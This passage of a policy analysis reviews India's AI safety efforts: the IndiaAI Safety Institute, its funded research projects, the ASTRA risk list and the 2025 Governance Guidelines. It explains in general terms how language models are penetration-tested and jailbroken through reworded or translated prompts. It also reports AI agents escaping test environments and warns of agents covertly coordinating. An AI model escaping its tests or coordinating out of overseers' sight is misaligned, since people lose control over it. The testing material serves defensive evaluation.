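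The contract is not public, so it could contain safety conditions that the press did not report. If it doesn't, the government has missed an easy opportunity to set some. It can attach conditions to a subsidy without the licensing power that MeitY lacked in March 2024. The mission could make the last part of a subsidy depend on a published set of refusal, cyber and biological tests, and a developer that objected could turn down the subsidy and pay for its own chips.

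### Large models or applications

Critics and supporters of the mission disagree about whether India should train large models at all, rather than build applications on existing ones.

The case for Indian models starts with concerns about control. The Centre for Society and Policy cites long-term dependence on foreign suppliers, data security, and a shortage of models trained on Indian languages and circumstances. If Indian models are open, start-ups and students can build on them without paying a foreign company for each request. Srikanth Velamkanni, chief executive of Fractal Analytics, one of the selected teams, called the programme "a national mission to place India at the forefront of AI innovation". He also argued that models grounded in Indian languages and culture would be fairer.

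Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, criticises the mission's spending on computing. He argues that governments should subsidise things that would not happen otherwise, but computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it, and the chips will be outdated within a few years. He considers India's languages and dialects its real advantage, yet the mission allocates 23 times as much to computing as to datasets.

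Sahdev is right that the price of a given amount of computing falls, and the reports of idle chips strengthen his case. But he concedes that the subsidy lets developers move a few years sooner, which is a long time in AI. A team that waited until 2029 for cheaper chips would also have missed three years of practice in training models. His argument supports spending more on data better than it supports not building models, since a developer needs good Marathi and Tamil data even more if it trains a model from scratch.

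Others would put usefulness first. Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India and South Asia, argued that India should aim for AI that is affordable, useful and secure, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going amid global calls* (2026). MeitY also told the newspaper that much of India's work was on applications and on models for domestic needs, rather than on competing directly with the most advanced systems. Takshashila Institution noticed the same emphasis in the 2026 budget speech, in which all 11 mentions of AI were about uses such as farming, education and public administration.

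The mission's spending does not clearly match either side's position. Applications have their own pillar, with 6.6% of the budget, while most of the computing subsidy has gone to models. But many of those models are small and built for specific tasks, which is close to what the advocates of applications want. The two sides disagree mainly about a few expensive general-purpose projects, especially BharatGen's plan for a trillion-parameter model. The case for these projects depends on whether Indian hospitals, banks and ministries choose the resulting models over foreign ones, and there is little public evidence on that yet.

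The choice also affects who has to do the safety work. A country that concentrates on applications depends on foreign developers for safety, as the Pune bank did. If India trains large models and releases the weights, Indian developers become responsible for finding dangerous abilities before release. Few people in India have done that work, and the mission's safety budget, about $2.3 million over five years, would not pay to train many more.

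## The IndiaAI Safety Institute

MeitY announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 to coordinate Indian research and testing on AI safety. The institute comes under the pillar of the IndiaAI Mission that gets 0.2% of the mission's budget. By October 2026 the institute had a published mandate and a plan for a network of partner institutions, but official accounts mentioned no director, laboratory or completed model test. The pillar also funds 13 research projects, mostly on bias, privacy and deepfakes. MeitY had invited proposals for all 13 before it announced the institute.

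### From consultation to announcement

India attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after which Britain announced the first national AI safety institute. By the following August, Carnegie Endowment (2024) was arguing for an Indian one. It said an institute could give expert backing to the safety tools the IndiaAI Mission was already developing. It also expected companies to support an institute, reasoning that a country able to test AI systems has less need for burdensome regulation.

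A month later, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) described a more divided debate. Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, had discussed the idea with people in industry, government and civil society. Supporters pointed out that the government might not have people who could test AI systems. Sceptics asked whether the institute would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation", and whether India was considering it only because Western governments wanted it to. Companies had some reason to be suspicious, since the government had issued the March advisory six months earlier.

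MeitY then consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies on the institute's scope and how it would operate. On 20 December 2024, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had decided how to select the institute's members. The junior minister, Jitin Prasada, answered neither question in his written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), which reports on every pillar of the IndiaAI Mission and lists 27 planned training labs by town.

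Vaishnaw announced the institute about six weeks later, together with 18,000 GPUs and the call for proposals that led to Sarvam's models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would do research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". The announcement did not mention dangerous capabilities or tests of foreign models.

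### A hub and its cells

The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office hands out work to partner institutions. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, invited partners to apply on 9 May 2025 and extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Universities, research bodies, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies could each submit one proposal.

For example, a university in Chennai with experience in Tamil speech recognition would state in its application which areas it could work on. If the hub selected it, the university would set up a dedicated "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub would then assign the cell a task that matched its expertise, perhaps testing how well voice assistants refuse harmful requests in spoken Tamil. The hub could change the assignment as needs changed. Together, the cells form the institute's "decentralised capacity",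 in the call's words.

The government funds the partners through grants-in-aid, which it gives for a stated purpose and on stated conditions. The ministry, MeitY, exercises control through IndiaAI, whose chief executive, Abhishek Singh, was also an additional secretary at the ministry when Vaishnaw announced the institute. The call mentions no independent board.

The institute's budget is unclear. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, has no separate line for the institute in its budget table. If the institute has no other funds, the hub, the cells and the 13 projects must share the safety pillar's ₹20.46 crore. Split among the projects alone, that would be about ₹1.6 crore ($180,000) each, which might support a small university team.

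The design suits a country with 22 scheduled languages, since no single office could hire experts in all of them. It is less suitable for secret work, because a developer that shares an unreleased model wants to know exactly who can use it, and a loose network of universities and companies makes that hard to guarantee. The design could also create a conflict of interest. The call is open to companies with AI expertise, so a firm that sells language models could run a cell and help write the benchmarks for its own products. The hub could avoid both problems by running sensitive tests itself, but it would need its own technical staff.

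The institute's mandate has four parts: research on Indian safety tools and benchmarks, guidelines and frameworks, training, and preparing India for "next-generation AI systems". Only the last seems to relate to frontier AI, and the call does not explain what it involves. The Governance Guidelines of November 2025 later added the testing of AI systems and the evaluation of emerging risks. The mandate does not let the institute demand a model from a developer or delay a release, so in practice it is an adviser, which answers O'Brien's first question.

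### Established, or being established?

Official sources disagree about whether the institute has been established. The May 2025 call for partners says it "has been established". In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported that it "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". But a government release from later that year, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance through Collaboration and Innovation*, says it "is being established".

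The press is just as inconsistent. On 23 September 2026, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the government had established the institute. Eight days later, Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an institute. MeitY has created a programme with a name, a mandate and an application process for partners. In the Hindustan Times article, an institute is an organisation that tests AI models for risk and develops the science of measuring them. On the public evidence, India does not yet have one. The ministry's wording in the 2026 release also implies that the institute was not fully set up.

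Neither the call for partners nor the 2026 release names a director or gives a number of staff, a budget or an address. Applicants had to send questions about the call to a MeitY email account labelled for a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international body that India had chaired. The 2026 release names no partner that has opened a cell. An institute can do useful work before it has an office, but one that had evaluated a major model would normally publish at least a summary.

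There is no sign of access to foreign models before release either. The nearest equivalent is a request to the United States for access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use an advanced model to secure important software. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, described the request in July 2026, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He wanted to "stress-test our systems" with the model, and estimated that existing models could do 60–70% of the job. This would use the model to test Indian software, whereas a safety institute with early access tests the model itself to find out what it could do in the wrong hands.

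### India and the international network

India took part in the talks that led to an international network of AI safety institutes but was not a founding member. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, India joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a ministerial statement on cooperation. Ten countries and the European Union made a separate agreement to launch the network. Writing that September, Chaudhuri described India only as "in attendance".

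Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute*, a December 2024 article, discusses how India should act "as part of this global network", but its evidence is the ministerial statement. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its founding members included Kenya but not India, which did not yet have an institute to send. The January 2025 announcement, the call for partners and the 2026 release do not mention the network, so there is no good reason to think India has joined since.

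Membership would give Indian researchers a say in shared testing methods. It would not automatically give India access to unreleased models, since each developer decides who gets access. Kenya's membership shows that a country can take part without a frontier developer of its own.

### The 13 research projects

MeitY chose the projects in two rounds. It had selected the first eight by December 2024, when it opened the second round. A committee picked five of the more than 400 proposals submitted in that round. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced the winners in October 2025.

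| Theme | Project | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Removing learned material from generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| Bias | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets | IIT Roorkee |
| Bias | Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Bias | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Bias | Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
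| Privacy | Machine learning that protects personal data | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Privacy and explanation | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Deepfake detection | Saakshya, a system of several cooperating AI agents | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Deepfake detection | AI Vishleshak, for video, audio and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
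| Deepfake detection | Detecting cloned voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |
| Auditing | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for audits with public participation | Civic Data Labs |
| Auditing | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Security testing | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

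Several of these projects address problems that Indians already face. A police forensic service, for example, has an immediate use for a tool that detects forged signatures or cloned voices. According to the 2026 release, the teams were still working on the projects.

None of the titles refers to AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. But the projects on unlearning and penetration testing use techniques that also matter for frontier safety. The official lists give only titles and teams, so the explanations below describe the techniques in general.

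#### Machine unlearning

If a hospital's patient files end up in a language model's training data, traces of them are spread across billions of weights, not stored as separate records that someone could delete. The surest remedy is to remove the files from the data and retrain the model from scratch. For Sarvam's larger model, that would mean processing another 12 trillion tokens. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get nearly the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

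In a common version, engineers prepare a "forget" set, containing the material they want to remove, and a "retain" set of ordinary text. They measure the model's loss on each, meaning how badly it predicts the text. Normal training reduces the loss. Unlearning adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the patient files, while the first term keeps it good at everything else. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The model can still reproduce a patient's record if λ is too low, and may also lose much of its medical knowledge if λ is too high.

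Checking whether unlearning has worked is hard. A model may stop answering a question in English but still answer it in Hindi. Engineers can also test the altered model by training it briefly on related text. If the lost material comes back after a few training steps, the weights still contained most of it.

For frontier safety, the forget set would contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Unlearning would be particularly useful for open-weight models like Sarvam's, because a model that lacks the knowledge can reveal little of it even after someone removes its safety training. Current techniques often fail to remove the knowledge fully. The title of IIT Jodhpur's project does not specify what models should forget, and privacy and copyright are also common reasons for unlearning.

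#### Penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. For a language model, the tester first defines a failure, such as revealing another customer's account details. A program then generates attacks, often by rewording known tricks, translating them or hiding them in documents. It sends the attacks to the model and collects the replies. A second program or a person judges which attacks succeeded, and the tester reports the success rate for each kind of attack.

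Automation helps because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The Pune bank saw no successes in 1,000 English attacks, so it could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 333. It would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching a trick that works once in 10,000. In Marathi, where the trick worked once in 200, 1,000 attempts would have found it more than 99% of the time.

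The judging step is a weak point in Indian languages. If the second program handles Marathi poorly, it may count a successful attack as a refusal, and the bank will underestimate how often attacks succeed. People who speak the language have to check a sample of the program's decisions.

A tool of this kind measures whether a model's safeguards hold, but not what the model could do without them. To find that out, evaluators usually turn the safeguards off and give the model a difficult task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They need the developer's cooperation or access to the weights, as well as people who know how to attack a network. Anvil would not replace frontier evaluations, but it could give Indian testers some of the skills and software they would need for them.

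### ASTRA, an Indian list of AI risks

The most detailed attempt to define AI safety for Indian conditions, *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), came from outside the institute. Most of the researchers work at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi. The EkStep Foundation, a non-profit, funded the research. *ASTRA* classifies AI risks for India. It argues that foreign lists of AI risks miss problems such as caste discrimination, and that testing Indian systems against foreign standards amounts to "algorithmic colonization".

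They define an AI safety risk as a hazard caused by a flaw in a system's design. As a rule of thumb, they ask whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the harm. A lending model that rejects Muslim applicants because of their names is a safety risk, since better training could fix it. So is a user's malicious deepfake, because a better-designed tool would not have made it. A flood that destroys a data centre is not a safety risk, nor is an autonomous weapon that kills its intended target, since the weapon is working as designed.

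The researchers built the list in seven steps. They collected research and news reports about AI in India, chose the fields in which risks came up most often, and listed the cases in each field. They separated safety risks from other harms, grouped similar cases into categories, recorded the causes, and merged the results into one list. The causes cover when a risk arises (development, deployment or use), whether the AI or its user is responsible, and whether the harm is intended.

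The result has 37 specific classes of risk in nine broader categories.

| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Bias and exclusion | A credit model trained on upper-caste, urban borrowers |
| Social | Toxicity | A lender's chatbot that threatens and shames borrowers |
| Social | Hallucination and error | A bank chatbot that invents a Reserve Bank circular |
| Social | Situational awareness | A learning app that will not run on a state's old tablets |
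| Social | Security and privacy | A lender's dashboard that leaks parts of customers' tax numbers |
| Frontier and socio-structural | Human–computer interaction | Lawyers who lose their skills by relying on a chatbot |
| Frontier and socio-structural | Socioeconomic and environmental | Artists in Bengaluru who lose work to AI |
| Frontier and socio-structural | Dangerous capabilities | A model that explains how to make harmful biological compounds |
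| Frontier and socio-structural | Lack of interpretability | A job applicant rejected on an unexplained score |

The list's strongest entries cover details that a tester in London would be unlikely to think of. For example, many Indians use initials to conceal their caste, so names are sensitive in a way that most foreign privacy tests do not cover. One entry describes speech software that misinterprets tribal students' filler sounds and switches the lesson to another language.

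ASTRA uses some terms in ways that can mislead readers who know the frontier-safety literature. "Situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it, but in ASTRA it refers to whether a system's designers allowed for power cuts, slow internet and old hardware. ASTRA also uses "frontier" much more broadly than usual, to include unemployment and electricity use. Only one of its 37 classes, dangerous capabilities, concerns a severe risk specific to the most advanced models.

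Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their first version focuses on education and lending, with farming, health and other fields to follow. They also acknowledge that it does not estimate how likely each risk is, because India has too few records of AI harms. They plan to collect more records through workshops, freedom-of-information requests and voice messages on WhatsApp.

The paper says that each class corresponds to a concrete event, but some of the examples read like hypothetical scenarios. The one on biological compounds, for instance, names no model, place or date. The paper's scope is also inconsistent in places. It excludes economy-wide job losses, yet "increased inequality and unemployment" is one of the 37 classes.

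ASTRA also excludes loss of control. Aggarwal and colleagues group it with other catastrophic risks that are "speculative in India's current deployment landscape". That was a reasonable choice in February 2026 for a study of school software and loan apps. It looks weaker after the incidents that Business Standard described in September, in which AI agents got out of their test environments and acted in ways their developers had not intended. These incidents count as safety risks under ASTRA's own rule of thumb, because a new version of the agent could conceivably prevent them.

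### Local harms or frontier models

People who want an Indian institute disagree about what it should do. Chaudhuri's proposal was the least conventional. He thought the body did "not even need to be called an institute", and imagined a centre at a leading technology university, or at a hub for social projects, where engineers from Kenya and Nauru would work with colleagues from Germany and the United States on farming, water and health. The centre would offer cheap computing, adapt open models to local data, and leave regulation to the ministries. Negotiators had told him that access to computing mattered at least as much as risk, which they considered the main concern of Britain and the United States.

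The plan is more about spreading AI than testing it. It addresses the worry about bureaucracy and might win allies among developing countries. But the IndiaAI Mission already pays for cheap computing and open models from much larger budgets, and Chaudhuri does not explain which safety tests the centre would run.

Others have argued more directly for concentrating on harms inside India. Tech Policy Press argued that the institute had to focus on India's own circumstances, whatever it contributed abroad. In October 2026, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* wanted India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests of foreign models should cover Indian languages, regional accents, caste, religion, gender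 and economic differences.

This argument appeals in large part because it is practical. A team can test a released chatbot for caste bias with an ordinary paid account, without permission from a foreign company or government. The harms are already happening, and American and British testers are unlikely to prioritize them.

The case for frontier testing became more prominent after a series of new models and incidents in 2026. The Hindustan Times article warned that if India waited, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world. Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), argued that India should be able to assess frontier models itself and decide when they were safe enough for its conditions. Kulkarni was concerned about critical infrastructure, including UPI, phone networks and health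 care. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) also called for independent checks.

Independent testing can be useful to India even if the country does not build frontier models and cannot change them. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", and concluded that it needed the ability to test AI systems independently more than another set of principles. A deployer with reliable test results can refuse to connect an agent to a payment system, or fix its own software before attackers get a tool that can find the flaws.

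Cost and access are more serious obstacles. Experts who can test a model's hacking ability are scarce and can earn far more in industry than on a government grant. A developer may refuse to share an unreleased model, or the American government may forbid it. Padmanabhuni proposed a regulator that could demand tests and delay releases. India's large market would give it some leverage, but a regulator without skilled testers could only delay a model, much as MeitY would have done under the March 2024 advisory.

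The two kinds of work overlap more than the debate suggests. The institute could start by testing whether models already on sale refuse to help make malware or pathogens as reliably in Hindi, Tamil and Marathi as in English. This would not require early access, and the hub-and-spoke network would be an advantage. The results would protect Indian users and help foreign developers, who have fewer people able to run such tests. A record of doing this well would probably be India's best argument for seeing the next model before its release.

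## The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published on 5 November 2025, are the government's broadest statement on managing the risks of AI. A committee of academics, officials and people from the technology industry wrote the guidelines, which are non-binding. They recommend that regulators apply existing laws, that companies adopt safeguards voluntarily, and that the government create new bodies to coordinate policy. By December 2026 the government had set up the two main coordinating bodies, but there was no sign of a working national database of AI incidents or of new liability rules.

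### From draft to final text

Work on the guidelines began in November 2023 with a subcommittee on AI governance, part of an advisory group under Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, led the subcommittee, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the business group USISPF. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals.

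In July 2025, MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review the comments and write the final version. Ravindran chaired this one too. Two other members of the subcommittee returned: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. Five of the 11 members worked for MeitY, IndiaAI or the telecom department, and none came from a digital-rights group. The committee also included Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the 2024 Carnegie India study of AI regulation. The launch announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), gives committee member Kalika Bali's employer as Microsoft Research India, while the Governance Guidelines list Bali only as an adviser to IndiaAI.

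The emphasis changed a great deal between the draft and the final guidelines. Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) quotes the draft's position that "regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm". The final text has a principle called "Innovation over Restraint". According to *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a newspaper report on the launch, the committee also removed much of the earlier material from NITI Aayog and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It instead took its principles from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank of India committee.

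The institutions changed less. The subcommittee had already proposed a coordinating committee of ministries, a technical advisory body and an incident database, and the final version kept all three in some form. Three people, including the chairman, worked on both versions, so new authors can't fully explain the change in emphasis. Pressure from the consultation or from MeitY may have contributed, but the final text contains no explanation for the change.

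### Seven principles, six areas and a timetable

The committee calls its principles sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules or sayings. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* sets them out as follows.

| Sutra | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People must be able to trust the technology, its builders and its supervisors |
| People First | Humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible |
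| Innovation over Restraint | Responsible innovation comes before caution, "all other things being equal" |
| Fairness and Equity | Developers should design and test systems to avoid discrimination |
| Accountability | Responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk and the care it took |
| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators should get clear explanations |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems should detect anomalies, give early warnings and use resources efficiently |

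The principle "Innovation over Restraint" is milder than its name suggests, because the words "all other things being equal" make it a tie-breaker. If two rules would prevent the same harm, a regulator should choose the less restrictive one. The principle doesn't help a regulator decide how much innovation to give up to prevent a serious harm. The committee's advice to regulators is more direct. It tells them to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing unless they are necessary, a standard that MeitY's March 2024 permission clause would have had trouble meeting.

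The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two largely continue the IndiaAI Mission's work on computing, data and training. The committee argues that developers need affordable computing to run safety evaluations as well as to train models. It also wants police and prosecutors to learn how to investigate crimes that involve AI.

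On policy, the committee recommends reviewing existing laws and amending them where they have gaps. One example is the law against prenatal sex selection. An AI model that analyses medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wants the government to check whether the law covers this. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company could test a new system with some legal immunity if it published what it had tested, which safeguards it used and what risks it observed.

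Several recommendations rely on a "techno-legal" approach, which means building a legal requirement into software so that the software enforces it. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system that financial firms use to share a person's data once a digital consent token authorises it. A version for AI training would use the same method to control which personal data went into a model and would leave a record for auditors. The committee acknowledges that the privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some tests, and that the system has little influence on a model after training. For example, a system that protected patients' records during training could not stop the finished model from helping a hacker. MeitY launched a handbook on the training version in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing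 framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

The timetable has three stages but almost no dates. In the short term, the government should create the new institutions, develop an Indian risk framework, look for gaps in the law, work out who is liable for harm and prepare the incident database. The medium-term tasks include opening the database, publishing common standards, amending laws and trying out sandboxes. New laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" come in the long term. The nearest thing to a deadline is a suggestion that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule for the accountability measures within 9–12 months, or by about November 2026.

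### Loss of control gets more space than bias

The committee names six kinds of risk:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of training data
- bias and discrimination
- transparency failures, such as using personal data without consent
- systemic risks, such as dependence on a few suppliers
- loss of control
- threats to national security, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons

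The India AI Governance Guidelines also say that children and women need special protection, children mainly from recommendation algorithms and women from sexual deepfakes. They call for India to develop its own classification of risks based on evidence of actual harm.

The guidelines list two of the three severe risks in frontier AI safety, cyberattack and loss of control. They omit the third, biological misuse, and never mention biological weapons. They also don't define a frontier model, set a threshold for dangerous capabilities or recommend that developers test for such capabilities before release.

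The document divides its space more evenly among subjects than its hands-off reputation suggests. These approximate word counts cover the main passages on each subject and exclude the summaries, lists of recommendations and annexures.

| Subject | Words |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and checking where content came from | 430 |
| Loss of control | 250 |
| National security | 170 |
| Vulnerable groups | 120 |
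| Bias and discrimination | 110 |
| AI agents and systems that might outperform humans | 80 |

The guidelines devote about 660 words to deepfakes, vulnerable groups and bias combined, and about 500 to the other three subjects. Loss of control gets more than twice as many words as bias, though fairness also has its own sutra and is mentioned briefly throughout the document.

The bigger difference is in the committee's recommendations. It calls deepfakes a "growing menace" that requires immediate action, and asks for an expert committee to develop global standards for authenticating content. According to the Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government had already proposed binding labels for AI-generated content in a separate draft, and new rules on such content were in place by February 2026.

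To reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, the committee recommends that a person be able to review or override its output at critical points. Where a system acts too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggests automatic limits such as circuit breakers, which halt the system when something goes wrong. It also recommends regular tests, audit trails and reporting procedures in critical sectors. These measures are useful for a deployer such as the bank in Pune, which could provide human review by requiring an employee to approve every transfer.

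They are less adequate for a danger the committee raises a few pages earlier. It warns that advanced AI systems may "create covert protocols" or work together in ways that cause a "disruptive loss of control". An employee who approves transfers one at a time is unlikely to notice two AI agents coordinating through ordinary-looking messages. Detecting that would take specialised tests of the models, probably with the developer's help.

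The guidelines discuss highly capable systems only briefly. In the introduction, the committee notes that some experts speculate AI will outperform humans in scientific research and other fields within a decade, and asks what this would mean for governance. It mostly recommends monitoring developments through foresight research, simulation exercises and expert briefings on new capabilities.

### What the government had set up by December 2026

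| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Set up in April 2026 under a slightly different name |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Set up in April 2026 |
| Stronger AI Safety Institute | Mandate published, but no completed model test made public |
| National incident database | Planned, with no public sign of a launch |
| Graded liability | A recommendation, not law |
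| Voluntary measures | Some codes and standards available to companies |

#### The two committees

The drafting committee wanted a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate ministries and regulators. MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The minister for electronics and information technology chairs it, and the Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member.

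The membership list in Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* includes no regulators, although the committee had suggested including the Reserve Bank, the telecom regulator and several others. The omission is odd because the Governance Guidelines leave most enforcement to regulators. The list also omits the home and foreign ministries, but it includes a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

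The group's name includes "Economic" because it must also assess which jobs AI will affect and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether India has the data, skills and laws to handle them. It could use "defer" to hold back a risky use of AI, but its terms of reference give it no explicit power to enforce that decision on a private company.

MeitY set up the expert committee on the same day. Its *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members: the ministry's secretary, two IIT professors, including Ravindran, and representatives of the industry bodies Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware manufacturers' association. The drafting committee had also wanted experts in law and national security, but no seat is reserved for them. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance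 Framework* notes that the ministry had not yet announced a first meeting or specific priorities.

#### The incident database

The proposed database would collect reports of harm caused by AI. A hospital or bank would file a report in a standard format with a local database, perhaps one run by its regulator. A national system would search all the local databases for patterns, and officials would use the results to develop the Indian risk framework. The committee wants confidential reporting without the threat of penalties, so that companies are willing to admit mistakes.

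The January 2025 draft defined an incident broadly. According to a press report reposted by SFIT Library (2025), a blog, incidents could include discriminatory results, system failures and "unexpected emergent behaviour". That would cover an AI agent that did something its developer had not intended, even if no attacker was involved.

A year later, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office released a white paper that still described the database as something to create, according to NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras has proposed a detailed design for it, and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted a format for reports.

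The delay matters because the committee wants risk rules to follow evidence of harm, and the database is its main way of collecting that evidence. Voluntary reporting would also leave gaps, because companies have the least reason to report their most embarrassing incidents. Cybersecurity incidents are an exception, since organisations must report them to CERT-In within six hours.

#### Voluntary measures and rules for particular sectors

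The voluntary measures include company principles, technical standards, public commitments, self-certification and audits. Of the committee's examples, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems is the most relevant to frontier models. To encourage companies to take part, the committee suggests government certificates, technical help and access to sandboxes. It also hopes that competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees will expose companies that break their promises.

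Some regulators are moving towards firmer rules. In October 2026, the telecom regulator proposed that telecom companies adopt risk policies for AI, require approval before using it and report serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). The committee expected binding duties to develop this way, one sector at a time. Work on copyright has been slower. A government committee finished its first paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and promised another within two months, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it had not prepared one.

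### When a hospital's AI tool causes harm

Suppose a hospital in Nagpur uses an AI tool to read chest X-rays. An Indian start-up built the tool on a general-purpose model from an American company. The tool marks a patient's scan as normal, and the hospital sends the patient home without asking a radiologist to check it. Eight months later, a doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan.

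The most useful law in the committee's annexures is the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, which covers deficient services and misleading advertisements. The patient could bring a claim against the hospital for deficient service. If the start-up had advertised 99% accuracy without evidence, the consumer authority could also fine it or order it to correct the advertisement.

Other laws would apply only if the facts were different. The start-up might have broken the data protection act if it had trained the tool on patients' scans without consent, but that would be a separate wrong. The hospital would have to notify CERT-In if an attacker had tampered with the tool, but a misread scan is not a cyber incident. The annexures do not mention medical-device rules or the law of negligence, and the patient's lawyer would want to check both.

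The Indian Council of Medical Research also has ethical guidelines for AI in health care. They call for bias audits, independent ethics review, human oversight and a clear division of responsibility between developers and health providers. A hospital that ignored them would look careless, even if the guidelines alone did not entitle a patient to compensation.

The committee's voluntary measures might have prevented the harm. Under its advice on human oversight, a radiologist would have checked the scan before the hospital sent the patient home. The hospital would also have had a complaints channel in several languages, and the start-up would have published a report on the tool's risks. The hospital could have reported the missed diagnosis to the incident database, had the database existed. But neither the hospital nor the start-up would have broken the law merely by ignoring the Governance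 Guidelines.

The committee wants liability to be "graded", with each company's share depending on what it did, how much risk it could anticipate, and how much care it took. The hospital would bear most of the blame if the start-up had warned it that the tool often missed tumours in images from portable X-ray machines, but the start-up would bear more if it had hidden those results. The American company would probably be the least responsible, unless it had promoted its model for diagnosis or concealed a known fault.

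These are only plausible readings, because the committee gives no formula and no law has adopted the scheme. For now, the patient would mostly have to deal with the hospital, and whether the hospital could recover money from the start-up would depend heavily on their contract. The Data Security Council of India published a discussion paper in October 2026 on how existing legal doctrines apply to AI agents from several suppliers, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). Such advice can't create new rights for patients, though it may help companies write better contracts.

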